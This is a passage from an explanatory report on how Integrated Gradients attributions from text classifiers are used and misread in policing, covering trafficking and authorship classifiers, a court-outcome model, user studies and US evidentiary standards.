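Rodriguez Perez planned to look for new signs of human trafficking in escort advertisements by training a classifier to recognise risky advertisements, using Integrated Gradients to find the phrases that raised its scores, and asking experts whether those phrases pointed to trafficking. The attributions mainly revealed a fault in the classifier, which had learned to treat phone numbers as a sign of risk.

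### Labels without confirmed cases

The project started with about 5 million advertisements but no list of confirmed trafficking cases. DeliverFund, a non-profit that helps police fight trafficking, supplied most of the advertisements, and Rodriguez Perez collected the rest from the website Skip the Games. About 90% were exact duplicates. Removing these and advertisements without descriptions left 515,865.

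Rodriguez Perez linked advertisements that shared an image, phone number, email address or social media handle, and treated each set of linked advertisements as a group. Every advertisement in a group got a positive label, meaning a risk of trafficking, if the group met either of these conditions:

- Two of its locations were more than 300 miles apart.
- It contained at least two different phone numbers, two email addresses, or three handles from the same social media platform.

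A label like this is a proxy label, meaning that it comes from a rule of thumb rather than an established fact. The rule assigns a positive label to an independent escort who tours distant cities or changes phone numbers, and it misses a trafficker who stays in one city and uses one phone.

The rules labelled about 16% of the advertisements positive. If the estimate that 5.5% of advertisements involve trafficking held for this collection, only about a third of the positive labels would be right even if they included every real case. The two conditions also picked out largely different groups, and Rodriguez Perez acknowledges that they may therefore be poor predictors of trafficking.

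The rules ignored suspicious keywords because a classifier trained on keyword labels would just find the same keywords again. But phone numbers also appear in the text of advertisements. The software replaced each one with a token meaning "phone number", which hid the digits, but the classifier could still detect that a number was there.

In the test set, positive advertisements averaged 0.97 phone numbers and negative ones averaged 0.43. But negative advertisements were five times as common, so they contained about 70% of the phone numbers. A phone number was therefore weak evidence even of the proxy label, let alone of trafficking.

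### What the risk classifier had learned

The better of two classifiers, a RoBERTa model, had a precision of 0.55 on the test set, so 55% of the advertisements it flagged had positive labels. Its recall was 0.37, so it found 37% of the positive advertisements. These figures imply roughly the following results:

| Proxy label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,100 | 6,900 | 11,008 |
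| Negative | 3,300 | 54,400 | 57,730 |

The classifier did much better than random flagging, which would have a precision of 0.16. But it was predicting the output of the rules, so some of the 4,100 hits were probably advertisements by independent escorts, and some of the 3,300 false alarms may have involved trafficking. Rodriguez Perez also trained a classifier to tell whether two advertisements were linked. It had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.86, but the published attributions are for the weaker risk classifier.

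To find suspicious phrases, Rodriguez Perez added up the attributions of the tokens in each phrase and averaged the total over all the phrase's occurrences. Each of the ten highest-scoring six-token phrases occurred only once. Rare phrases easily reach the top of such a list by chance, because they have few or no other occurrences to average out an unusually high score. If a phrase's score typically varies by 0.82 from one advertisement to the next, its average over ten advertisements varies by only about 0.26.

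Rodriguez Perez therefore made a second list of more frequent phrases, in which the phone-number token stood out. One influential token can account for several phrases on the list, since up to six overlapping six-token phrases contain it. A separate comparison of the special tokens confirmed that the phone-number token made a very strong positive contribution on average.

The printed formula divides each token's total by the norm of that token's own attributions, an error that makes comparisons between tokens unreliable. If the software followed that formula, the phrase lists deserve little trust. The conclusion about phone numbers has other support, because the highest-scoring advertisements repeatedly offered a choice of two phone numbers, which the labelling rule rewarded. Deleting the phone-number tokens and rescoring the advertisements would have tested that conclusion more directly.

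The classifier may also have used an advertisement's length as a shortcut. The 1,000 highest-scoring advertisements averaged about 717 characters, while those classified as negative with the highest confidence averaged about 222. Short advertisements often lack the contact details that the rules needed to link them to others.

The three special tokens that lowered the score most stood for information that the labelling rules did not use. By elimination, these were names, Instagram handles and other usernames. Rodriguez Perez suggests that the labelling had not biased their attributions. However, all three were more common in positive advertisements than in negative ones. The classifier may have been using them to correct for its reaction to phone numbers, in which case the same bias would explain their negative attributions too.

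The phrase lists also covered only advertisements that the classifier had correctly flagged. An investigator would learn more from the 3,300 false alarms, which could show what misleads the classifier.

### Promise and result

The project's abstract promises insights crucial for law enforcement, but the experiments chapter calls the result "unfavorable as far as the interpretation of the results is concerned". An officer who read only the abstract might treat a highlighted phone number as a new sign of trafficking, even though the highlight came from the rule used to label the data.

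Experts in information systems and criminology considered the shaded advertisements useful for analysing the language. Their approval is evidence that the shading is plausible, but it did not improve the classifier's ability to recognise trafficking.

Rodriguez Perez tried two changes to the rules. Requiring three phone numbers instead of two only slightly reduced the imbalance between positive and negative advertisements. Dropping the rule about contact details made the distance rule decisive, and the difference in how often locations appeared grew substantially.

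Another proposal is to delete the special tokens. This would remove the most obvious shortcut, but the classifier might still recognise an advertisement with a phone number from nearby words such as "call" or "text". The most useful proposal is to have experts label advertisements. Comparing their labels with the proxy labels would show how good the rules are, although an expert's opinion isn't proof that a crime occurred.

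### Do similar highlights identify an author?

Saxena and colleagues trained a classifier on escort advertisements for a different task, recognising who had posted each one. Their IDTraffickers dataset contains 87,595 advertisements from the website Backpage, posted between December 2015 and April 2016, with 5,244 vendor labels. They do not claim that all the advertisements involve trafficking.

Software extracted phone numbers from the advertisements, connected advertisements that shared a number, and labeled each connected set as one vendor. Saxena and colleagues dropped vendors with fewer than five advertisements and masked the digits of the phone numbers before training. Their benchmark classifier, a small transformer called DeCLUTR, had a macro-F1 score of 0.8656, which is high for a task with thousands of possible answers. But Saxena describes the phone numbers as proxy labels for the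 vendor's identity, so the score measures how well the classifier recovers groups of phone numbers from text.

Saxena and colleagues explained individual predictions with the transformers-interpret package, which relies mainly on Integrated Gradients. They compared the highlights in a correctly classified advertisement with those in the most similar advertisement from the training data. Both advertisements had the same punctuation around the masked phone number. The researchers concluded that similar writing patterns and attributions "confirm" that the advertisements came from the same vendor.

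This conclusion is too strong, because the attributions explain why the classifier assigned both advertisements to the same vendor. If the classifier associates that vendor with slashes between digits, the attributions will tend to highlight the slashes in both advertisements whether or not the vendor wrote them. The similar highlights largely repeat the classifier's prediction, so an investigator shouldn't count them as a second piece of evidence.

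The researchers report an error that shows the problem. The classifier confused two vendors whose advertisements both contained long runs of question marks and mentioned Japanese services. The highlights were again similar, even though the vendor labels were different.

Researchers would have to measure how often similar highlights occur in correct and incorrect links to know how strongly they support a link. Suppose they occur in 90% of correct links and 60% of incorrect ones. If a link has an 80% chance of being correct before anyone looks at the highlights, finding similar ones raises that chance only to about 86%. Saxena and colleagues give examples of highlights but don't report these rates.

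The punctuation around the phone number could be a habit of the writer, but it is also connected to the labels, which depend on the phone number. A vendor may copy the number from one advertisement to the next with the same slashes in place, so the classifier could recognise the number's layout without learning much about the rest of the vendor's style. Researchers could test this by removing the whole phone number, including its punctuation, and measuring how many vendors the classifier still recognises.

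### Wrong predictions or wrong labels?

Saxena and colleagues suggest that some of the classifier's apparent errors come from mistakes in the labels. Someone who uses two phones and never lists both numbers together would get two vendor labels. If the classifier recognised the person's style but predicted the other label, that would count as an error even though it had identified the right person.

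Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis*, also question the reliability of vendor labels based on phone numbers, citing earlier work that found more complete links by also matching images. They linked their own collection of more than 240 million advertisements through identical text and near-identical images.

However, general doubts about the labels don't show that the two vendors the classifier confused were the same person. They might have copied each other's advertisements or hired the same writer. An investigator who blames every wrong prediction on a labelling mistake can't discover that the classifier is wrong. Evidence from outside the text, such as a shared payment account, could help establish whether the vendors were the same person.

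Linking by images and text has the opposite risk, because people who reuse the same photograph or template can end up in one group. Freeman and colleagues had to use a language model to break up one giant group, and they assumed that each of the smaller groups belonged to a single person or organisation. Their labels are therefore proxies too, although they draw on more information than phone numbers alone.

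Saxena and colleagues also compared two vendors' grammar and most highlighted words, and took the differences as a sign that the vendors were separate. This inference has a similar weakness, because training rewards the classifier for finding any difference between two labels, even if one person is behind both. Suppose someone writes one advertisement for each of two phones and reposts both with small changes. The classifier can learn to tell the two templates apart, and the attributions will then highlight different words for the same author.

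The researchers acknowledge that attribution methods can be inconsistent, as they had already seen in VendorLink, and advise against relying solely on the analysis in a prosecution. An investigator could still use such a link to decide which advertisements to compare by hand or which records to request.

### What a court-record model relied on

In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) used Integrated Gradients to study a model that predicts what will happen at the next hearing in a criminal case. They trained it on 2,533 cases and 19,459 hearings from one mid-sized US city. The 20 possible outcomes include setting bond, refusing charges and a guilty plea, and one hearing can have several.

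A BERT model turned the clerk's notes from each hearing into a list of 768 numbers. Another transformer then combined these lists with information about the charges, earlier cases, bond amounts, court and defendant. The attributions stop at the 768 numbers, so they can't show which words in the notes mattered.

The model scored 0.57 on micro-F1, a measure that combines missed outcomes and false predictions over all the hearings. Guesses based on how common each outcome was scored 0.18. For this comparison, Rosen and Culotta gave the model the true number of outcomes at each hearing. Without that number, it scored 0.52 to 0.53.

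They also removed some of the inputs and measured how much the score fell. The table compares these results with the attributions. Its fourth column divides each attribution by the number of values in the input:

| Input | Values | Mean attribution | Attribution per value | Fall in micro-F1 when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's notes | 768 | 110.7 | 0.14 | 0.038 |
| Current charges | 192 | 42.0 | 0.22 | not reported |
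| Prior charges | 192 | 18.8 | 0.10 | not reported |
| Outcomes of the previous hearing | 96 | 9.5 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Race, gender and age | 32 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Number of prior cases | 1 | 0.4 | 0.43 | not reported |

The clerk's notes had the largest attribution, and removing them caused the largest fall. Rosen and Culotta conclude that the notes were the dominant source of information. The removal test is the stronger evidence, because the size of an attribution here depends partly on how many values the input has. Rosen and Culotta acknowledge that the 768 values for the notes are not directly comparable with a single number such as the count of prior cases.

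They also report each attribution as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the same outcome. This keeps the inputs in the same order, so it doesn't solve the problem. Dividing by the number of values changes the order completely and ranks the notes well below the number of prior cases. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the method of comparison, although dividing isn't necessarily better, since many values can together represent one fact.

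"Dominant" may also overstate the notes' importance. Without them, the model still had a micro-F1 score of 0.53, or 93% of the original. Removing both the notes and the previous hearing's outcomes lowered the score by 0.062, more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. The two inputs probably contain some of the same information, so the model could partly make up for losing one by using the other.

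The attributions also don't show what influenced the judges. Clerks write the notes to record what happened in court, and a note that mentions the next scheduled step may help a model predict that step even if the note didn't influence anyone's decision. Another type of neural network, trained on the same inputs, performed about as well as the transformer and might have relied on those inputs differently.

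### Why low attributions don't rule out racial bias

Rosen and Culotta also changed one fact about a defendant at a time and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. The probabilities moved by an average of 0.32 percentage points when the number of prior cases changed, 0.17 when age changed and 0.09 when race changed. Rosen and Culotta conclude that the model relies more on legally relevant information than on demographic information.

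The attributions support this conclusion less well than the researchers suggest. Race, gender and age together had about eight times the attribution of the number of prior cases, although changing the number of prior cases had the largest effect on the predictions. This is probably again because the model uses 32 values for the demographic information and only one for the number of prior cases. The combined figure for race, gender and age also makes it impossible to tell how much race contributed.

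Even if the model ignored the race field, its predictions could still differ by race. Suppose a model predicts jail solely from the number of prior cases, and each prior case raises its logit by 0.5. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, its members might average four prior cases while everyone else averages two. If a person with two prior cases has a logit of 0, the predicted probability of jail is 50% for that person and about 73% for someone with four. The race field would have an attribution of zero, and changing it would not affect the prediction.

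The clerk's notes could also carry information about race, for example through the names of relatives or places. This might help explain why removing the demographic fields lowered the score so little. Changing the race field while keeping the notes and charges the same tests only the direct effect of that field.

The average change of 0.09 percentage points covers many hearings and outcomes, so the effect could be larger for some of them. The model gave Black defendants a higher probability of having a public defender appointed and of a finding that there was probable cause for the charges. Rosen and Culotta note that the direction of these differences is consistent with earlier research on racial disparities in criminal courts.

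To find out whether the model treats groups fairly, researchers would also have to compare its error rates for defendants of different races. Rosen and Culotta did not do this, and they state that their results don't establish equal performance. To find out whether the court itself treats people fairly, researchers would have to compare similar cases and examine how people came to be charged.

The researchers made their most useful findings for court observers without Integrated Gradients, by comparing confident predictions with actual outcomes and then reading the clerks' notes. In one domestic abuse case, the model gave a 99.5% probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the court issued no order. The clerk had noted that nobody had given the court the victim's information. In a similar case, the defendant had not been brought to court.

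### Evidence of use by police and courts

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients with SHAP on a RoBERTa classifier for harmful online comments, a task close to some police work. SHAP concentrated on explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread attribution more widely over the context. The paper presents both methods as ways to help human moderators and diagnose errors. Its data came from public comments, not criminal investigations.

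Work on extremism and grooming has used other approaches or focused on classification. Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, trained a classifier on 839 quotations from terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians. They report that it correctly detected attitudes associated with extremism 81% of the time and with terrorism 97% of the time. Their summary describes a display for analysts but doesn't mention Integrated Gradients. The quotations came from a public website and may be much easier to classify than private messages.

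*A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) tested transformers on conversations with different degrees of grooming risk. It notes that most systems learn from decoy conversations, and that researchers dispute how well these represent real grooming. As with proxy labels, a classifier could learn habits of the decoys that real children don't share. Attributions highlighting those habits would expose the problem only if someone compared the habits with genuine conversations.

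A police-funded project is closer to operational use. The Police STAR Fund's *Revolutionising digital forensics child sexual exploitation workflows through linguistics AI technology* describes DRAGON-Spotter, a tool that searches chat logs from seized devices for grooming language. Swansea University developed it, and West Mercia Police is a partner in the project. The published summary doesn't say that the tool uses Integrated Gradients.

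There appears to be no published account of police using Integrated Gradients on a text classifier in a live investigation, or of a court considering the resulting attributions as evidence. Police don't always disclose their tools, so unreported use is possible. The classifiers' developers don't claim such use. Saxena leaves deployment and practical testing to future work, and Rosen and Culotta say nobody should use their model to influence decisions about individual defendants. There also appears to be no published study that applies Integrated Gradients to criminal threats.

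The clearest success of Integrated Gradients in this field is therefore the discovery that a trafficking classifier relied on phone numbers. Rodriguez Perez could check that finding against the labelling rules and the classifier's most confident predictions, without establishing whether any advertiser was a trafficker. An agency could do the same before using a classifier, by checking the tokens that have the largest attributions against its labelling rules.

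## Reporting attributions to people who will act on them

An officer who receives one shaded message usually has only the shading, the score and their own experience to judge it by, with no labelling rules to check it against. Experiments on readers give some idea of how officers will use this information.

### Do highlights change readers' judgement?

In *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024) used highlights from Integrated Gradients in an online experiment with 114 people. Each participant read 20 sentences and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with labelling each one racist or misogynistic, first from the sentence alone and then with an explanation. One group of 38 saw the words shaded green and red, another saw a list of the words with the highest total attributions in the training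 data, and the third saw both.

No layout changed the ratings significantly (p-values from 0.72 to 0.98). But the estimated effect for shaded words was −0.22 with a standard error of 0.63, so a real shift in either direction is still possible. The researchers had also chosen the group size to detect a large effect (0.84 standard deviations), so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

The task may explain part of the result, since one participant found the language "very obvious" and people who already know their answer have little use for highlights. An officer who is unsure what a coded message means might rely on the shading more. The ratings measured opinions, so the experiment can't show whether highlights made anyone more accurate. Some readers did notice faults in the classifier, though. One pointed out that it had left "big lipped" unshaded despite the phrase's racist connotations.

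*The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) describes another experiment, in which readers saw some deliberately wrong highlights. The coloured highlights marked possible hallucinations (false statements by a language model), and the researchers reversed the labels on 10 of 20 samples. Readers' accuracy showed no clear change (p = 0.23). However, the reversed labels always came last, on samples that readers hadn't seen in the other conditions, so practice or easier samples could have hidden any harm. The instructions also warned readers that the highlights were imperfect.

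Good highlights can save time. In *HoT* (2025), people took about 47 seconds to check each of a language model's answers when highlights linked the answer to facts in the question, nearly 25% faster than without them. The paper also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made readers less accurate. An agency with thousands of tips would benefit from the speed, but it first needs to know whether its highlights are good or poor.

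### Agreeing with the model and catching its errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) sums up several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. Other studies found methods that made people rely on the system less, but these methods didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on it.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose officers review 150 flagged messages, of which the classifier flagged 100 correctly and 50 wrongly. These results are invented:

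| | Correct flags accepted | Wrong flags rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 85 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 115 of 150 |
| With highlights | 95 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 115 of 150 |

The officers are right 77% of the time in both rows, but they accept ten more wrong flags with highlights. An agency that tests its own display should therefore report results for correct and wrong flags separately.

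Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did separate them in *IXAM*, when they tested a tool that explains authorship classifiers. Users can explore groups of authors that the classifier treats as similar, read a description of their shared style, and highlight examples in the texts. Three graduate students each completed ten tasks, five with this tool and five with fixed descriptions of style. In each task, the classifier had matched a mystery author to one of three candidates, and the student had to decide whether the match was right.

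The students made 13 correct decisions out of 15 with either kind of explanation, but their confidence differed more. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged about 4.9 with the new tool when the classifier was right and 3.2 when it was wrong. With the fixed descriptions, it averaged about 4.2 when the classifier was right and 4.3 when it was wrong.

Alshomary and colleagues take the drop in confidence as a good sign, because an explanation of a wrong match ought to make less sense. But the students were rating confidence in their own decisions. A student who correctly spots a wrong match should be confident, so the drop could also mean that the tool left them unsure. Each student saw only two wrong matches per tool and always used the new tool second, after a demonstration by one of its developers. The developers also warn that the explanations may not be faithful to the classifier. A forensic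 linguist can't infer much from this study except that the tool is usable.

Readers' preferences are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare words highlighted by layer-wise relevance propagation with written explanations of why a classifier had called a review fake or genuine. People preferred the written explanations on all six measures, by 0.66 to 1.29 standard deviations. The analysis treated six ratings from each person as independent, which overstates its precision. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so both probably reflected how much people liked the explanations overall.

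The study didn't measure whether either format helped people spot a wrong classification. A language model wrote the explanations around cues that people look for in fake reviews, such as contradictions and awkward grammar. Such an explanation can sound right without describing what the classifier did. Participants also found the written explanations more persuasive, which is a drawback when the classifier is wrong.

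### What police officers do with explanations

The largest experiment on this topic with serving police is *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). It gave 124 Dutch officers written scenarios, such as a cash machine robbery, and asked them to choose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places, sometimes with a short reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway.

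On a seven-point scale, officers trusted the recommendation about 0.4 points more when it matched ordinary police judgement (p = 0.003). Adding a reason raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which was not significant (p = 0.328). If officers treat highlighted words the same way, they will accept "cash" because they already find it suspicious and dismiss "sunday" as a glitch, even when "sunday" exposes a fault in the classifier.

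Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 members of the public. Over eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and an AI system's advice, then chose an area to patrol. Some got no explanation, and others got text, pictures or both. Officers who got both reported average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. With 12 officers spread over four conditions, that difference is only suggestive. Among members of the public, trust didn't differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.479).

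No type of explanation helped either group follow good advice and reject bad advice. The officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds. The AI system was right in four rounds and the notes were right in five, so an officer who always followed the notes would have done slightly better. The researchers had decided which answers were correct, because nobody can know where the crimes would have happened.

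A larger experiment, with 717 members of the public, had a different result. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested a mock version of a Dutch police system. Every type of explanation tested increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

Officers can misread an explanation even when they find it helpful. Van Genderen (2023), in *A User-Centered Explainable AI Visualization Study for Enhancing Decision Making*, designed a display with the Dutch police's AI laboratory. Decision makers could name the features behind a risk classification but couldn't tell which had contributed more, and they found the uncertainty score hard to interpret. Zocholl and colleagues, citing interviews by Herrewijnen and colleagues, warn that people without a prior opinion sometimes misread an explanation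 so badly that their decision contradicts both the explanation and the model's output.

Red Cross analysts who tested the system in *xSPAM* were also often sceptical of word-level attributions, but they found displays of the model's confidence clear and useful.

These findings apply only partly to highlighted evidence. The experiments with police used maps and short reasons instead of shaded text, and the experiments with shaded text used members of the public, who had no theory of a case to defend. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a chapter on police use of AI, discusses the limits of general laboratory studies and of studies of a single application. No published experiment appears to have tested forensic examiners or judges making decisions from Integrated Gradients highlights. It is safest to assume that an explanation can raise trust without improving decisions, as the small study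 of retired officers suggests.

### Can the pattern of highlights expose an error?

Highlights would be more useful if they looked different on wrong predictions. Dhara and Sheth looked for such differences in their classifier for harmful comments. On 4,000 test comments, it flagged 196 harmful ones correctly, flagged 118 harmless ones by mistake and missed 120 harmful ones. They describe these patterns:

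| Prediction | Typical attributions |
|---|---|
| Harmful comment, flagged | Spread over several words |
| Harmless comment, flagged | Concentrated on one word |
| Harmful comment, missed | Weak and scattered |

A single swear word or political term could plausibly set off a false alarm, but the researchers picked the examples by hand and didn't count how often each pattern occurred. The only Integrated Gradients figures they print are for a harmless comment that the classifier got right, in which "away", "war" and "to" had the highest attributions.

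An investigator would need those counts. About 38% of the classifier's flags were wrong. Suppose one word dominated the attributions in 70% of the false alarms (about 83) and 30% of the correct flags (about 59). Then 58% of the flags with one dominant word would be wrong. A reviewer could sensibly check those flags first, but throwing them out would mean losing about 59 harmful comments.

The pattern for missed comments is even harder to use. Reviewers who see only flagged comments never see the 120 misses. If they looked through the unflagged comments, they would probably find weak and scattered attributions in many of the 3,566 harmless ones too.

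### Common misreadings

In the advertisement about Mia, the +0.7 on "cash" is a share of a logit, which a reader could mistake for a 70% chance of trafficking. If the classifier simply added up the words' contributions, +0.7 would double the odds, raising a probability of 50% to 67% but one of 95% only to about 97%. Transformers don't simply add up words, so this conversion is only a rough guide. Colours are even harder to interpret, because rescaling can give the darkest word in a harmless message the same shade as the darkest word in a threat.

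A red word lowered the classifier's score compared with the baseline, which is easy to mistake for evidence of innocence. For example, a classifier might give "please" −0.6 because polite messages in its training data were mostly harmless, but "Please don't make me hurt you" is still a threat. A suspect's lawyer can't use the negative number to show that the message was friendly.

An unshaded word may still have been essential, so readers shouldn't skip the unshaded parts of a text. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) examined cases in which a language model had copied its answer from the text it was given, but the answer was missing from the explanation's five highest-ranked tokens. In about half of the failures sampled from two of the four datasets, the explanation highlighted the wording of the question instead. The researchers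 selected these cases because the explanations had failed, so the sample doesn't show how often explanations fail this way.

Shading also encourages people to read words one at a time. "Kill" in deep green looks alarming until the reader sees that the phrase is "kill the lights". A display should always include the full sentence, and a list of top words from a long chat log should link each word to where it occurred. One participant in the study by Naveed and colleagues asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining why it was relevant. An analyst can write such a note only after testing how changing the word affects the classifier's output.

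### A report on one message

Everything in this example is invented. A classifier sorts messages from seized phones into "blackmail" and "other", and it flags this one:

| pay | me | by | friday | or | i | send | the | photos | to | your | boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The analyst files the following record, which has enough detail for another analyst to repeat the work:

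| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer | Blackmail classifier 1.3, based on BERT; tokenizer 1.3; 12 words, one token each, none cut off |
| Training and test data | Messages from closed cases, labelled by two officers |
| Score explained | "Blackmail" logit minus "other" logit, 2.4 |
| Baseline | Mask tokens with the start and end markers unchanged; score −0.6 |
| Path and steps | Straight line, 300 steps |
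| Completeness gap | −0.02 on a total of 3.0, or less than 1% |
| Normalisation | None in the figures; colours scaled to the largest attribution in this message |
| Repeat runs | With 600 steps, no word changed by more than 0.01. With a padding baseline, "photos" and "pay" stayed on top but "friday" fell from third to sixth. In five retrained copies, "photos" was in the top two every time and "pay" four times. |
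| Removal results | Deleting "photos" and "pay" lowered the score by 1.7, more than 63 of the 65 other pairs did. Replacing them lowered it by 1.2, more than 57 of the 65 did. |
| Known error rates | Among 2,000 test messages, 100 were blackmail. The classifier flagged 120 messages, of which 78 were blackmail, and missed 22. Of 40 messages that scored between 2 and 3, 31 were blackmail. |
| Limit of the claim | The score depended heavily on "photos" and "pay". This does not establish that the message is blackmail, who wrote it or whether any photos exist. |

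A report should give error rates as much space as attributions. A score of 2.4 converts to a probability of 92%, but only 31 of the 40 test messages with similar scores, or 78%, were blackmail. The 78% figure applies only if the phone's messages resemble the test messages. If blackmail is rarer on the phone than in the test set, a larger share of the flags will be wrong.

Agencies can't assume that resemblance. In the German project VIKING, police partners could not supply any training text, according to the final report by Universität der Bundeswehr München (2025), *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz für polizeiliche Anwendungen (VIKING)*. The researchers used substitute data and say that police would have to adapt the methods to other data before using them in practice.

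The reported error rate also has to be for the kind of result the reader will act on. One of the project's models searched chat logs for sexual predators. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.986 for finding suspicious conversations but only 0.620 for finding suspicious lines. An officer who heard only the first figure would trust a marked line far too much.

Few officers will read the whole record, and they shouldn't have to. Zocholl and colleagues recommend plain language, few words and numbers, only one numerical measure, and tests of whether users interpret the explanation correctly. The analyst can follow this advice by putting a short note on top and attaching the record for anyone who needs to check it:

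> The classifier flagged this message as possible blackmail. Of 40 test messages with similar scores, 31 were blackmail. The score depended mainly on "pay" and "photos". The classifier cannot identify who wrote the message or determine whether the threat is real.

Officers should read the message and write down their own view before they see the note. This won't stop them from favouring advice that matches their view, but it lets the agency see when the classifier changed someone's mind. If the agency mixes in messages whose status it already knows, it can also measure whether those changes were improvements.

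The note should refer officers back to the rest of the evidence. Marcel Robeer, who developed tools for testing AI models used by the Dutch police, told Utrecht University (*An AI toolkit for uncovering hidden biases in police algorithms*) that AI models can add supporting evidence but "no case is built on them alone".

### Substitutions and word counts

A substitution test can show a reader more than shading does. The analyst changes one word, keeps the sentence readable and reports the new score. For the blackmail message, the invented results are:

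| Change | Score | Probability from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 92% |
| "photos" to "invoice" | 0.3 | 57% |
| "pay" to "call" | 1.1 | 75% |
| "or" to "and" | 2.2 | 90% |

The last row shows a weakness that is less clear from the shading. The word "or" makes the original message a threat. With "and" in its place, "Pay me by friday and i send the photos to your boss" could come from a photographer who is waiting for payment, yet the classifier's output barely changes. An officer can understand this without learning what a baseline is, and will know to check whether the sender had a business reason to write.

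The test also corrects a likely misreading, that a word's attribution is the amount the score would drop if the word were changed. "Photos" has an attribution of 0.9, but changing it to "invoice" lowers the score by 2.1, partly because "invoice" suggests ordinary business. Because the drop reflects both the loss of "photos" and the addition of "invoice", the analyst should try several replacements and report them all. Otherwise the analyst could pick the one that makes "photos" look most important.

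A simple word-count model is another option. It gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_w c_w n_w$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs, $c_w$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Suppose $b$ is −1.5, and the weights are 1.2 for "photos", 0.9 for "pay", 0.6 for "boss", 0.2 for "friday" and zero for the other words. The message then scores 1.4, and a reader can check the whole explanation by hand. Deleting "photos" lowers the score by exactly 1.2 in this message and in any other where the word occurs once.

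However, the model ignores word order and context, so it would give the same score if the message read "pay your boss by friday or i send me the photos". Its weights also explain only its own score, so an analyst can't present them as the reasons for the transformer's score. An agency should still train one for comparison. If it catches as much blackmail as the transformer with no more false alarms, the agency can use it instead and won't need Integrated Gradients.

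Word lists can also help people learn how a transformer generally behaves. Freitas dos Santos et al. describe an experiment by Arora et al. with a classifier for fake hotel reviews. Integrated Gradients highlights on individual reviews didn't help people predict how the classifier would label new ones. But people who saw a list of influential words from a simple linear model trained to imitate the classifier could use it to edit reviews and lower the classifier's confidence.

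That result suggests that officers' training should include a list of the classifier's most influential words and examples of its mistakes. For a particular message, the analyst can use the highlights to choose which words to substitute, but should also test small words, such as "or", that have little or no highlighting.

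## Whether attributions meet the standards for evidence

The record on the blackmail message lets another analyst repeat the work. Judges ask different questions, which become harder to answer as a case moves from a lead to a search to a trial.

### Leads, searches and trials

In the United States, police generally need no particular level of suspicion to read a public advertisement or to choose which tip to check first. A classifier with many false alarms can still be useful for these tasks.

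A search warrant or an arrest requires probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described this as a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime, considering all the circumstances together. The Court has never set a percentage. The closest precedent for a classifier may be *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which concerned a drug-sniffing dog. The Court held that a dog's alert can supply probable cause if the dog has performed well in controlled tests. Nobody has to explain how the dog recognises the smell, but the defendant must have a chance to challenge the tests.

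By the same reasoning, a magistrate should give more weight to the classifier's test results than to its shading. Of the 40 test messages that scored about as high as the blackmail message, 31 were blackmail. That looks like a fair probability if the phone's messages resemble the test messages. The shading doesn't increase that probability, because it adds no new fact about the sender. A warrant application that lists the flag and the highlighted words "pay" and "photos" as separate grounds counts the same evidence twice.

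The application should also mention known weaknesses, such as the word "or" having almost no effect on the classifier's output. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant that relies on deliberate or reckless falsehoods, and lower courts have applied the same rule to omissions.

At trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but no piece of evidence has to do so alone. Each piece must bear on a disputed fact and satisfy the rules of evidence, most of which don't apply to warrant applications or grand juries.

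### The US test for expert evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. The side that calls the expert must show that each of these is more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert's opinion applies them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges a flexible list of questions for deciding whether a method is reliable. The questions cover testing, error rates, standards, peer review and general acceptance.

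The answers depend on what the expert wants to tell the jury. An expert who says "the score depended mainly on 'pay' and 'photos'" is giving an opinion about the classifier. To go further and say "this message is blackmail", the expert needs evidence of the classifier's accuracy, which a heatmap doesn't provide. Jurors will rarely need an opinion about the classifier, since they can read the message themselves. It could help them if the classifier's behaviour is in dispute, for example because the defendant says it flags people for writing in a certain dialect.

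| Question | Integrated Gradients in general | The classifier | This message |
|---|---|---|---|
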